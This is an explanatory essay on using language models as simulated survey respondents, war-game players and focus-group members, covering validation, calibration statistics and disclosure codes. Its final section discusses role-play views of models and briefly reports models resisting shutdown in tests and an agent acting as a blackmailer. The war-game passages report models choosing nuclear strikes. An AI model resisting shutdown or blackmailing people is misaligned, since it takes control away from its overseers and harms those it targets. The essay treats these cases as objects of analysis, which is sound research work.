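The check measures only the first term. Calling the new case "near" means claiming that the second term is small. Researchers usually judge this by how similar the cases look to them, which can mislead. Hullman and colleagues point out that a person who can define a metaphor can normally recognise one, but models often pass one such test and fail the other. Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers gave wrong results even when only a product's price changed, which is about as near as a new case can be.

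Hullman and colleagues describe one way to make "near" precise. The researcher lists every scenario of interest, picks some at random, and collects human answers for those. Suppose the council is considering five levels of driving charge, four uses for the money, three starting times and four sets of exemptions, or 240 possible schemes. It asks real residents about 40 of them, chosen at random, and the simulation correctly predicts the majority view on 34. Its accuracy across all 240 is then probably between about 70% and 93%. This estimate holds even if the model has memorised some of the answers, because every scheme was equally likely to be chosen.

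The guarantee covers only schemes on the list, so it doesn't extend to a total ban on cars. It can't cover peasants or presidents, because a scenario can't be picked for checking if no human answers to it can be obtained. Whether such cases are "near" the checked ones remains a judgment. Calling a new case near is more reasonable when it lies between several checked ones, such as a $5 charge after good results at $4 and $6, than when it lies beyond them all.

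*LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025) notes that researchers often have to adjust an experiment's procedure before a model gives reasonably stable results. Without human data for comparison, they can see which adjustments make the simulation look plausible, but not which ones bring it closer to people.

Few studies have taken even the first step of testing models on unfamiliar material. Anthis and colleagues, who name generalisation as one of the field's five main challenges, reviewed 53 studies and found only one that compared models with people on new scenarios.

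### A war game with human players

In a war game, people play the decision-makers in an invented conflict. Governments use war games to think about events that are rare or have never happened, such as a war between nuclear powers. Language models could play thousands of these games cheaply.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) provide a rare comparison with human players in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, to advise a US president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, a US carrier group faces a swarm of small Chinese militia vessels, and the team recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team plans what to do next. The game offers 21 actions in all. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same materials, and in each simulated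 game a single model wrote the discussion among all six members of a team.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. "About as often" means the difference wasn't statistically significant, which is a loose standard with so few teams. If half of the 48 human teams choose an action, 80 simulated teams could choose it 15 percentage points more often and still count as a match. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but was more likely than the two newer models to fire at the Chinese vessels.

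Some of the differences matter a great deal to anyone studying leaders. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of some teams as a "strict pacifist" and every member of others as an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in what the teams did. In surveys, by contrast, personas tend to influence a model's answers too much. The simulated discussions may partly explain why the personas had so little effect on the teams, since the players made short statements and almost always agreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to argue their way to a decision. A simulation in which pacifists and sociopaths act alike can't show how much it matters who is president.

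The length of the discussion also changed the result. When they wrote out a conversation before choosing, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression, but all three models chose more actions in total, which took them further from the experts. Without human teams for comparison, a researcher would have had no reason to prefer one length to another.

Even a perfect match between the model and the experts would show only that the model predicts experts well in a war game, where they knew that nobody would die. Extending that result to a president in a real crisis requires another judgment about how similar the two cases are.

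### Models against models

Other researchers have had models play every side, with no human teams. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. In each run, one model played all eight invented nations, which interacted for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could send messages and choose up to three of 26 other actions, ranging from trade deals to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

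All five models escalated, sometimes very suddenly, and tended to build up their armed forces even when the game began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks made up about 7% of actions by the base version of GPT-4, whose stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." They were rare in the four post-trained models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched them in about 0.2% of actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

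These models are long out of date, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 is still useful evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the base model saw a shorter history of the game. But if a developer's training choices can move the nuclear rate from zero to 7%, the rate can hardly measure how national leaders behave. Rivera and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept about using models as decision-makers.

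*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

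At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation:

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

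Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last column came from random accidents in the game, which replaced a leader's choice with something more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Gemini's single all-out war was deliberate.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

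No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, but the game's rules discouraged these choices. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who made a concession while the opponent did anything more forceful would therefore lose ground. Because the result reflects both the models' behaviour and Payne's scoring, it can't be read simply as a discovery about nuclear crises.

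In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got a very different result by asking models for advice instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that could escalate, and eight models chose an action from a short list to recommend to a named country. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, for about 380,000 answers altogether. In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

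Payne's 95% is higher partly because it counts games instead of answers. Each of Payne's games had about 31 decisions (329 turns × 2 players ÷ 21 games). If every decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would contain at least one (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models and the set-up, such as Payne's rewards for escalation and the way hostile moves build on each other. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so its rate of nuclear use can only be given for a particular set-up.

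### Evidence about leaders or about advisers

Someone could read these results as evidence about human leaders in a nuclear crisis or about AI systems that might advise them, and Payne is interested in both. He thinks models could help test theories of strategy if researchers first calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning, and he reports that his games support several classic theories about threats, escalation and misjudgment.

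That support is weak as evidence about people. The models' training data include a great deal of Cold War writing on strategy, as Payne notes, so the models would probably reason in its terms whether or not real leaders do. The little human evidence we have also fits the games badly. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the obvious real counterpart to Payne's game, ended with concessions on both sides. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, while the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey. Payne's models never made even the smallest concession. He suggests two explanations, which the games can't decide between. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or real leaders' restraint may owe something to luck.

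The games are stronger evidence about AI advisers than about human leaders, because the model playing them could itself be the adviser. We don't have to assume that GPT-5.2 thinks like Khrushchev to learn from its games that it can choose nuclear strikes when it faces defeat at a deadline. An army that planned to use the model could test it further using the army's own instructions and documents. It doesn't matter much that the model was trained on the work of Cold War strategists, because the adviser would have the same training.

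We can also find some faults in an adviser without a human benchmark. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, but they compared each model's answers with one another. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, so two officers who asked the same question could get opposite advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Jensen and colleagues also report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

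Other patterns are harder to judge. Models recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, so some of the difference in the answers may be appropriate.

This stronger evidence is still limited, because Payne's models played leaders trying to win a game, whereas an AI adviser writes for officials who can ignore it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The studies therefore show tendencies that a buyer should test for, but not how likely an AI adviser is to cause a war.

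### Past populations and forbidden experiments

In *Chrono-Sampling*, Tamaki and Littvay propose simulating survey respondents from the past by "time-gating" the model, which means prompting it to use only what people knew at the time. Such a prompt can stop a persona from mentioning later events, but the model's probabilities still come partly from books written afterwards.

Suppose a historian simulates the cotton workers of Lancashire in 1862, when the American Civil War had cut off their mills' supply of cotton. Later accounts often say that the workers supported the North despite their hardship, and a model trained on those accounts will probably give its personas the same opinion. It would do so whether most workers held that opinion or historians had relied too heavily on a few public meetings. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the simulation provides almost no evidence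 of what the workers thought. Training a model only on texts from before 1863 would remove the hindsight, but the workers who left no writing would still be missing.

The historian could check the method on a later period that has polls. But that period would be long after 1862, and the model's training data may also include those polls.

The same problem is worse for famous experiments on cruelty and obedience. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks, and in the best-known version 26 of 40 (65%) continued to the highest level. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students played guards and prisoners, and the organisers stopped it after six days because the guards had become abusive. Textbooks have retold both experiments so often that training leakage is almost certain, so a simulation that reproduced Milgram's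 65% would prove little.

Kozlowski and Evans's approach would treat that match as grounds for simulating a riskier version of the prison experiment. But a result the model remembers doesn't test the simulation, so the riskier version would have no validated baseline to extend. Post-training could also distort the simulation in the other direction. If a simulated guard refuses to humiliate a prisoner, the refusal might reflect human decency or the habits of an AI assistant.

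As with the war games, the results are more useful when the model itself is the object of study. *Algorithmic Authority* starts from the Stanford prison experiment but examines whether language models behave differently when given authority over others. That is a reasonable question about software that may soon approve loans or supervise other AI agents.

### Uses that don't need a human match

A simulation can show that an outcome is consistent with a set of assumptions. Payne's games show that two sides can end up using nuclear weapons even when neither chooses all-out war, provided that escalation wins territory and both sides decide as these models do. The second condition is a large assumption that, unlike the premises of a thought experiment, nobody can write out in full. The first is easier to examine, because researchers could run the same games with a reward for compromise and see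 how much the result changes.

Simulations can also reveal possibilities that planners have missed. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and its opponent began to discount its threats. Just before the deadline, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. A planner who hadn't considered such an enemy can start considering one, and use other evidence to judge how likely it is. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman recommends a similar use in research design, with a model generating unusual but plausible data so that researchers can test whether their planned analysis would handle it. She contrasts this with treating the model as a "soothsayer".

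But the list will have gaps, because simulated players agree too readily and vary too little. A planner who relied on Payne's games would never have thought of the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis. If an outcome never appears in the simulations, that is very little reason to think it won't happen.

Forecasts are different because we can eventually check them against events. Suppose researchers simulate a border dispute 100 times before the two governments meet. One of the governments recalls its ambassador in 70 of the runs, so the researchers publish a forecast of 70%. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between it and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. This forecast scores 0.09 if the government recalls its ambassador and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.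 Over dozens of disputes, the simulation would have to score better than three alternatives: always saying 50%, forecasting from how often governments recall ambassadors, and asking the same model directly for a probability.

A good record would justify some trust in the simulation's next forecast about a dispute of the same kind, but much less in its forecast about a nuclear crisis, where leaders face pressures that none of the scored disputes involved.

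## How can simulated and human data be combined to support a conclusion?

When people can answer at least some of the questions, a researcher can use their answers to check or correct a simulation. Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies, which use the human answers at different points:

- Validate then simulate: the researcher shows that simulated answers match human ones in some cases, then relies on the simulation in similar cases.
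- Simulate then validate: the researcher uses a simulation to decide what to study, then studies it with people.
- Statistical calibration: the researcher collects human and simulated answers to the same question, and uses the human ones to estimate and remove the error in the simulated ones.

Hullman and colleagues consider the first two suitable for exploratory research. For confirmatory research they recommend calibration, because it is the only one of the three with statistical guarantees.

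### When simulated answers can replace human ones

The first strategy ends by using uncorrected simulated answers in place of human ones. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out two conditions that would justify this.

The first condition is that there is no training leakage. To see how common leakage is, Ludwig and colleagues took descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, gave GPT-4o the first half of each description, and asked it to complete the rest. It reproduced 344 of them word for word, and still reproduced 330 when told to ignore anything later than the date of the bill. Telling a model to forget the present is therefore an unreliable way to simulate the past. Researchers can test the model on material newer than its training data, or pick the test cases at random from a complete list, as with the council's 240 possible schemes.

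The second condition is that the model's errors leave the quantity being estimated unchanged. High accuracy doesn't ensure this. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know how political party relates to the size of donations, and fits this regression:

donation = β₀ + β₁ × party + noise

If party is 0 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans, β₁ is the difference between the two groups' average donations. Here are some invented figures for equal numbers of each:

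| | Real average | Simulated average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | $50 | $47 | −$3 |
| Republicans | $54 | $57 | +$3 |
| Difference (β₁) | $4 | $10 | +$6 |

The simulation gets the overall average exactly right, at $52, and is only $3 off for each party. But it makes the difference between the parties two and a half times too large. In general:

simulated β₁ = real β₁ + (average error for Republicans − average error for Democrats)

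The arithmetic is the same as for simulated experiments, with party in place of the treatment. The extra term disappears only if the model's average error is the same for both parties, which is unlikely because a persona's party tends to influence the model's answers too much.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, show that such errors can make confidence intervals misleading. They study labels that a model gives to documents, such as whether a social media post contains hate speech, but simulated answers raise the same problem. In an example with artificial data, a regression using labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

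The intervals fail because they allow for random variation but not for a consistent error in one direction. A consistent error of about 2.2 standard errors is enough to reduce coverage from 95% to 40%. Collecting more simulated data reduces coverage further. With four times as many cases, the standard error halves, so the same error is 4.4 standard errors and the interval contains the truth less than 1% of the time.

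Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model can safely replace a human measurement in every possible analysis only if it reproduces that measurement exactly. A researcher with one particular analysis in mind doesn't need an exact match, but still has to show that the model's errors don't distort the result. The obvious way to show this is to collect human answers to the same question, which researchers can then also use to correct the simulation.

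### The calibrated mean

The council wants to know what share of residents support the driving charge. It has basic information about every resident, so it can simulate an answer for each of 10,000 residents chosen at random. It surveys another 500 residents chosen at random and simulates their answers too.

For any group of people, the average human answer equals the average simulated answer plus the average gap between the two:

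average human answer = average simulated answer + average (human − simulated)

The council can estimate the two parts on the right from different people. The first part needs no human answers, so it uses the large group of N = 10,000. The second needs both kinds of answer, so it uses the small group of n = 500:

calibrated mean = (average simulated answer over N cases) + (average of human − simulated over n cases)

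Suppose simulated support is 60% among the 10,000. Among the 500, simulated support is 61% but real support is 44%, so the simulation overstates support by 17 points. Subtracting those 17 points from 60% gives a calibrated mean of 43%.

The model's errors don't bias this result, because they enter it twice with opposite signs. If the model overstates support by 17 points, that error adds 17 points to the first part and subtracts 17 from the second. Even if a useless model answers yes for everyone, the first part is 100% and the second is 44 − 100 = −56 points, so the calibrated mean is 44%, the same as the human average.

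The calibrated mean of 43% differs by one point from the 44% that the council would get by ignoring the simulation. The difference comes from rearranging the same formula:

calibrated mean = human average over n + (simulated average over N − simulated average over n) = 44 + (60 − 61)

The model predicted slightly more support among the 500 than among the 10,000. If its predictions are at least somewhat accurate, this suggests that the 500 support the charge slightly more than residents in general do, so the formula lowers the estimate.

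How far to lower it depends on how good the predictions are. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a refinement that multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

weighted estimate = 44 + λ × (60 − 61)

A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the basic calibrated mean. The weight that makes the estimate most precise is:

λ = r × (standard deviation of human answers ÷ standard deviation of simulated answers) × N/(N + n)

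Here r is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated answers for the same people. If r is 0.5 and both kinds of answer are equally spread out, the best weight is about 0.48 and the estimate is 43.5%.

The weight matters a lot when the model is mediocre. If the spreads are equal and the correlation is 0.3, the basic calibrated mean is only as precise as a survey of about 345 people, so the council would have got a more precise estimate from its 500 human answers alone. With the best weight, adding the simulation can't make the estimate less precise, at least in large samples.

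### How much the simulated answers add

Statisticians express the gain as an effective sample size, the number of people a survey would need to be equally precise without a simulation. The variance of an ordinary average of n human answers is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the answers. The formulas of Chen and colleagues give the variance of the estimate with the best weight:

variance = (σ²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

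A survey of m people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

For the council, N/(N + n) is 10,000 ÷ 10,500 = 0.952. If r is 0.5, then r² is 0.25 and the effective sample size is 500 ÷ (1 − 0.238) = 656. If r is 0.3, it is 500 ÷ (1 − 0.086) = 547. The table extends this to other correlations, and to an unlimited number of simulated residents:

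| Correlation (r) | Effective sample size with N = 10,000 | With unlimited N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 520 | 521 |
| 0.3 | 547 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 656 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 938 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 2,188 | 2,632 |

For a result near 50%, the 500 human answers alone have a margin of error of 4.4 points. The margin falls to 3.8 points with a correlation of 0.5 and to 4.2 with a correlation of 0.3. The last column shows that simulating millions of residents would hardly reduce it further, because the correlation limits how far it can fall.

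Correlations in real studies tend to be near the top of the table. The correlation was about 0.2 for the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested in 19 new studies. At that level, 10,000 simulated residents are worth 20 extra people. If a simulated answer costs a cent and a human one costs $5, the simulation would cost the council $100, which would also pay for 20 more interviews.

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats people as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may be informative. According to Hullman and colleagues, adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues, using 100 human responses from each of two large social surveys, found a gain of up to 14%.

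Part of the reason is that people's answers are partly random. In the data on 2,058 people that Ahn and colleagues analysed, noise made up 38.8% of the variation around the average answer. If that held for the council's question, a model that perfectly predicted every resident's lasting views would explain the remaining 61.2% and raise the effective sample size from 500 to about 1,200. Current models are far below that limit.

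Calibration works better for labelling documents. Ludwig and colleagues drew samples of 5,000 congressional bills and corrected a model's labels with human labels for 250 of them. In every combination of model, prompt and regression they tried, the corrected estimates were more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. The confidence intervals also contained the true value about as often as they should. Jessica Hullman warns against expecting similar gains from simulated participants, because trained coders agree about a document much more than people agree about a survey question.

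Even when calibration adds little precision, it reduces the problem of having so many ways to build a silicon sample. After calibration, every prompt gives an estimate of the same human quantity, and a bad prompt only makes that estimate less precise. A researcher who tries many prompts and reports the most convenient result can still mislead readers, but by much less.

### Calibrating an experiment or a regression

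The correction has to be for the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. In the donations example, the model's average error over everyone is zero, so correcting the overall average would leave the $10 difference between the parties unchanged. The researcher needs real donations from members of each party to estimate the two errors separately. Subtracting −$3 from the Democrats' simulated average and +$3 from the Republicans' gives $50 and $54, which differ by $4. Ludwig and colleagues do the same for regressions in general. Using the cases with human answers, they estimate how the model's error varies with party, or any other variable, and subtract the result from the simulated coefficient.

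In an experiment, the researcher calibrates the average in each condition and takes the difference. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* shows that such estimates can be unbiased even in small samples if the researcher follows certain rules when assigning treatments and collecting answers.

Calibration depends on the correlation across people within each condition. The 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported for survey experiments was a correlation across treatments, and showed that GPT-4 could distinguish large effects from small ones. A model can be excellent at predicting which messages work and still add almost nothing to the analysis of a trial if it can't predict which of the people who read the message will support the charge.

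*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that calculates how to divide a budget between people and predictions. As a rough guide, the paper expects modest gains when the correlation between predictions and human answers is above 0.3, substantial gains above 0.5 and large gains above 0.7. In its worked example, a researcher has $5,000, each human answer costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The best design uses 970 people and 7,500 simulated cases, each with one prediction per condition. Its standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 people and no predictions.

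That is as good as nearly doubling the number of people. But the data are artificial, and the predictions correlate with the answers at about 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other. Even with such good predictions, the best design spends 97% of the money on people.

### Whose answers the correction needs

Calibration can work even when the model is wrong, but only if the human data meet certain conditions. The most important is that the respondents come from the population the conclusion is about.

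Suppose the council gets its 500 answers from an online panel, and a fifth of residents don't use the internet. Real support is 43% among residents who are online and 65% among those who aren't, so overall support is 47.4%. The model estimates 60% for both groups. This is 17 points higher than the online panel's result, so the council subtracts 17 points for everyone and gets 43%. That corrects the estimate for residents who are online but worsens it for the rest, for whom the model was already 5 points too low. The survey alone would also have given about 43%, but the calibrated estimate has a smaller margin of error, so the council would be more confident in the wrong figure.

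Egami and colleagues' version of the method requires the researcher to know each case's chance of being selected for a human answer, and that chance must be above zero. The chances can differ, so if the council samples residents without internet access at half the rate of others, it can give each of their answers twice the weight. Hullman and colleagues also describe a method by Guerdan and colleagues for samples that don't match the target population. It needs a model of who ends up in the sample and a model of how people answer, and it remains valid if either model is correct. But no method can estimate the error for a group in which nobody has answered.

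This matters most for hard-to-reach groups, which are also the ones researchers would most like to simulate. The laboratory that couldn't afford to interview farmers in Peru can't calibrate its simulation with students in Lima, because the model's errors about students may be quite different from its errors about farmers. If the laboratory interviews 50 farmers and the simulated answers have a correlation of 0.3 with the real ones, adding 10,000 simulated farmers gives it the equivalent of about 55 interviews. The correlation may well be lower, since models tend to have less information about such groups. Calibration can therefore make a small sample of farmers slightly more informative, but the laboratory still has to recruit that sample.

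The same limit applies to subgroups in an ordinary survey. If only 30 of the council's 500 respondents are under 25, those 30 provide the only direct evidence of the model's error for young people.

Calibration also depends on how the researcher produces the simulated answers. The model must not have been trained on the human answers in the sample, or it will look more accurate for those people than it is for the other 10,000. This requirement is weaker than having no training leakage, because it allows the model to have seen the question before. Both sets of simulated answers must come from the same model, with the same prompt and settings. This consistency is harder to guarantee with a commercial model. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts changed from month to month, although its developer had announced no change.

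Finally, the human sample has to be large enough to estimate the gap and the weight reliably. An unbiased method is right on average over many samples but can still be far off in any one of them. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's error would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. For the council, with a gain of perhaps 50 people, the answer is probably yes. For a large health trial in which each participant costs hundreds of dollars, a 10% gain could be worth the extra work.

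### Simulating first

In the second strategy, the conclusion rests entirely on a later study with people, and the simulation only helps design that study. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), includes testing a questionnaire before fieldwork among the uses of AI respondents. Simulated respondents might reveal, for example, that people who say they don't own a car are still asked where they park it. This use is fairly safe because a person can confirm the fault by reading the questionnaire, whether or not the simulated answers resemble real ones.

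Choosing among interventions, a use that Ashokkumar and colleagues assessed, and searching for hypotheses both rely more on the model being right. Hullman and colleagues point out that a broad theory can suggest a huge number of possible effects, most of which don't exist or are small. They describe a study by Manning and colleagues in which a model simulated four social situations, such as bargaining over a mug. The model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Simulations are therefore most likely to go wrong when researchers use them to search for small effects.

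The human study will show whether a recommended idea fails, but it can't show whether ideas rejected on the basis of the simulation would have worked, because those aren't tested on people.

Suppose the council has 100 ideas for messages about the driving charge, and ten of them would work. In the replications by Cui and colleagues, simulations with GPT-4 produced a significant effect in 76% of the cases where people had shown one and 71.6% of the cases where they hadn't. If the council kept only the ideas with a significant simulated effect, at those rates it would keep about 72, of which seven or eight would work. The share of good ideas would rise only from 10% to 10.5%, and the council would discard two or three of the ten good ones.

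A small pilot with people is a poor filter too. With 30 people in each group, a study has about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so it would probably find just one of the ten good ideas, along with four or five that don't work. A simulation doesn't have to be very good to match that. But while a pilot misses good ideas at random, a simulation is likely to miss the same kind every time, such as messages that appeal to people the model portrays badly.

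Ranking the messages should work better than keeping the significant ones, since simulated effects are often in roughly the right order. But Hullman and colleagues warn that simulated rankings are less precise than they look, and that researchers can measure the difference only by comparing such rankings with human results. The council could test its ten top-ranked messages together with ten chosen at random from the other 90. If the random ten do about as well, the ranking helped little. Most of the effective messages the council missed would still be among the 80 untested ones, but it could estimate how many there are.

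If a whole field uses simulations to screen its ideas, it could miss many that are hard to simulate. Messeri and Crockett call this danger an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are searching all the testable hypotheses but are searching only those that suit the tool. For instance, they might study reactions to written messages, which are easy to simulate, and neglect reactions to tone of voice, which are not.

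### Simulated focus groups

Political campaigns have little time, so they may be tempted to skip the human study. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a party can use a simulated focus group, in which AI personas discuss a topic as a small group of voters would. Its advice depends first on the party's purpose. A party that wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue by talking to each other should always use people, because simulated participants agree too easily, drift out of character and suppress minority views.

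If a political party only wants to compare messages or find their weak points, a simulation may be acceptable, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and how closely the personas are based on data about real voters. Claudio Novelli, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), contrasts internal brainstorming, where a mistake does very little harm, with deciding whether to ally with another party, which he says should never depend on a simulated group. For the riskiest decisions, a simulation can suggest what to test, but the party needs to consult real voters before acting.

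Basing the personas on more data about voters is sensible but doesn't guarantee accuracy. Pew's digital twins were based on profiles of real people and still estimated public opinion poorly. So even a party with detailed personas needs to check them against real voters' responses to the kind of message it wants to test.

Human focus groups are not an ideal standard either. They usually have six to ten participants, not chosen at random, and one or two forceful people can dominate the discussion. Parties also use the results selectively in internal disputes. Novelli and colleagues fear that simulation will make this easier through "results shopping", where a faction runs simulations until one supports its position. Each new human group takes time and money, which limits how often anyone can try again. Novelli and colleagues therefore think it matters who commissions a simulation and who can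 see its raw output. Requiring the party to keep every run would help, because a faction could then not hide the simulations that went against it.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raises a different concern in the same programme as Novelli. If politicians learn what the public thinks from AI and repeat it to the public, the AI's version could influence what people believe. This could also undermine later checks of the simulation. If voters move towards the simulated opinion because politicians acted on it, a new poll will agree with the simulation more closely than an earlier one would have, and the method will seem more accurate than it was.

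### What researchers must disclose

The code of ethics that AAPOR (2026) issued in June states that AI-generated answers, including those from silicon samples and digital twins, do not come from research participants. It requires anyone who includes such cases in a study of public opinion to identify them as created by AI. It also reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for work whose main source of data is human respondents, so a company that questions 1,000 personas about an election can publish the result but can't call it a poll.

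AAPOR has also stopped reviewing the code on a fixed five-year cycle, according to its summary of the changes. It cites rapid changes in data collection and the growing use of AI as reasons for the revision. The task force led by Rothschild and colleagues has produced a tool to help researchers with disclosure.

The Insights Association, a US industry body for market research, has a code with a section that applies to every data point generated by AI, according to the association's guide *The Trust Conditions of AI driven Research*, written by a survey software company. The guide mentions human samples topped up with synthetic respondents and predictions of how a group would have answered questions it never saw, as well as fully simulated answers. In Courtright's *Code in Action*, a member of the association's standards committee says the aim is to make the use of synthetic data deliberate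 and transparent, without slowing innovation or endorsing it uncritically.

Mixed data make AAPOR's distinction harder to apply. The council's calibrated estimate uses 500 human answers and 10,000 simulated ones, so about 95% of the answers are simulated. But if the correlation between human and simulated answers is 0.5, the estimate is as precise as a survey of 656 people. By that measure, the 500 human answers provide about three-quarters of the information. Whether the council may call the result a survey depends on whether the main source is the one that provides most of the answers or most of the information.

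Readers also can't tell from an "AI-generated" label how accurate the data are. To judge a calibrated estimate, they need to know how the researcher chose the human respondents, how many there were, and how strongly their answers correlated with the simulated ones. The most useful addition is the estimate from the human answers alone. If the council publishes that estimate, 44%, next to its calibrated 43.5%, readers can see that the simulation changed the result by half a percentage point.

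## What does a model's conduct in a fictional scenario show about the model?

Researchers who simulate people have to check the output against real people, but when they study the model itself, they are testing the same program that a company might put in charge of its email. It is still unclear what a transcript reveals about that program. A novelist can write a convincing ransom note without planning a kidnapping, and a model may likewise write a character's misconduct without being disposed to act that way.

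### The assistant as a character

Much of the doubt comes from the role-play account of language models. An influential early version is "Simulators", a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus. Scott Alexander's summary, *Janus' Simulators*, explains that AI safety writers had expected an AI to be an agent that pursues a goal by itself, a genie that carries out orders or an oracle that answers questions. janus instead compared language models to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a chess player without favouring either. In the same way, a model that predicts text can write the lines of both a detective and a murderer without sharing the aims of either. Shanahan and colleagues drew a similar distinction between the simulator and its characters in 2023.

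The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) applied this idea to the assistant itself in *the void*. The first chatbot developers had a model predict what a helpful AI assistant would say, when the training text contained no such assistants. They specified a few traits, such as being helpful and harmless, but did not define the rest of the character. Models have since filled in some of it from what people write about language models. On this view, "Claude" is a character too, and a prompt can replace it with another.

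Some characters are much more stable than others. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation Selections from the Work* points out that post-training makes the chatbot persona the model's default identity. This persona appears in millions of conversations, so its habits are better evidence about ordinary use than those of a villain in one story. To interpret a test, we need to know whether the conduct came from the default character or from a different one that the prompt brought out.

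It can be hard to tell what a model's conduct in a fictional scenario shows about the model. A reader commenting on *the void* notes that an assistant will say it wouldn't resist being shut down, although models have resisted in tests. The tests may have brought out another character, or the assistant may describe itself wrongly, and a transcript of the resistance would look the same either way.

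### Playing a part with real tools

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare a model to an accomplished actor. An actor who plays a gangster may "kneecap" a rival on stage every night, but this doesn't show how the actor behaves at home. Summerfield and colleagues think a model's conduct in one fictional scenario likewise doesn't predict its conduct outside that scenario.

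The comparison with actors is less reassuring than it sounds. Actors use fake weapons, but an AI agent that has a working email account and plays a blackmailer sends a real email. Actors also have their own values, which they return to when the play ends. If models have no single identity, as Summerfield and colleagues say, there may be no self outside the role whose decency we can rely on. janus, quoted in *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, was looking for a word for role-play that did not imply that "someone is behind the mask".

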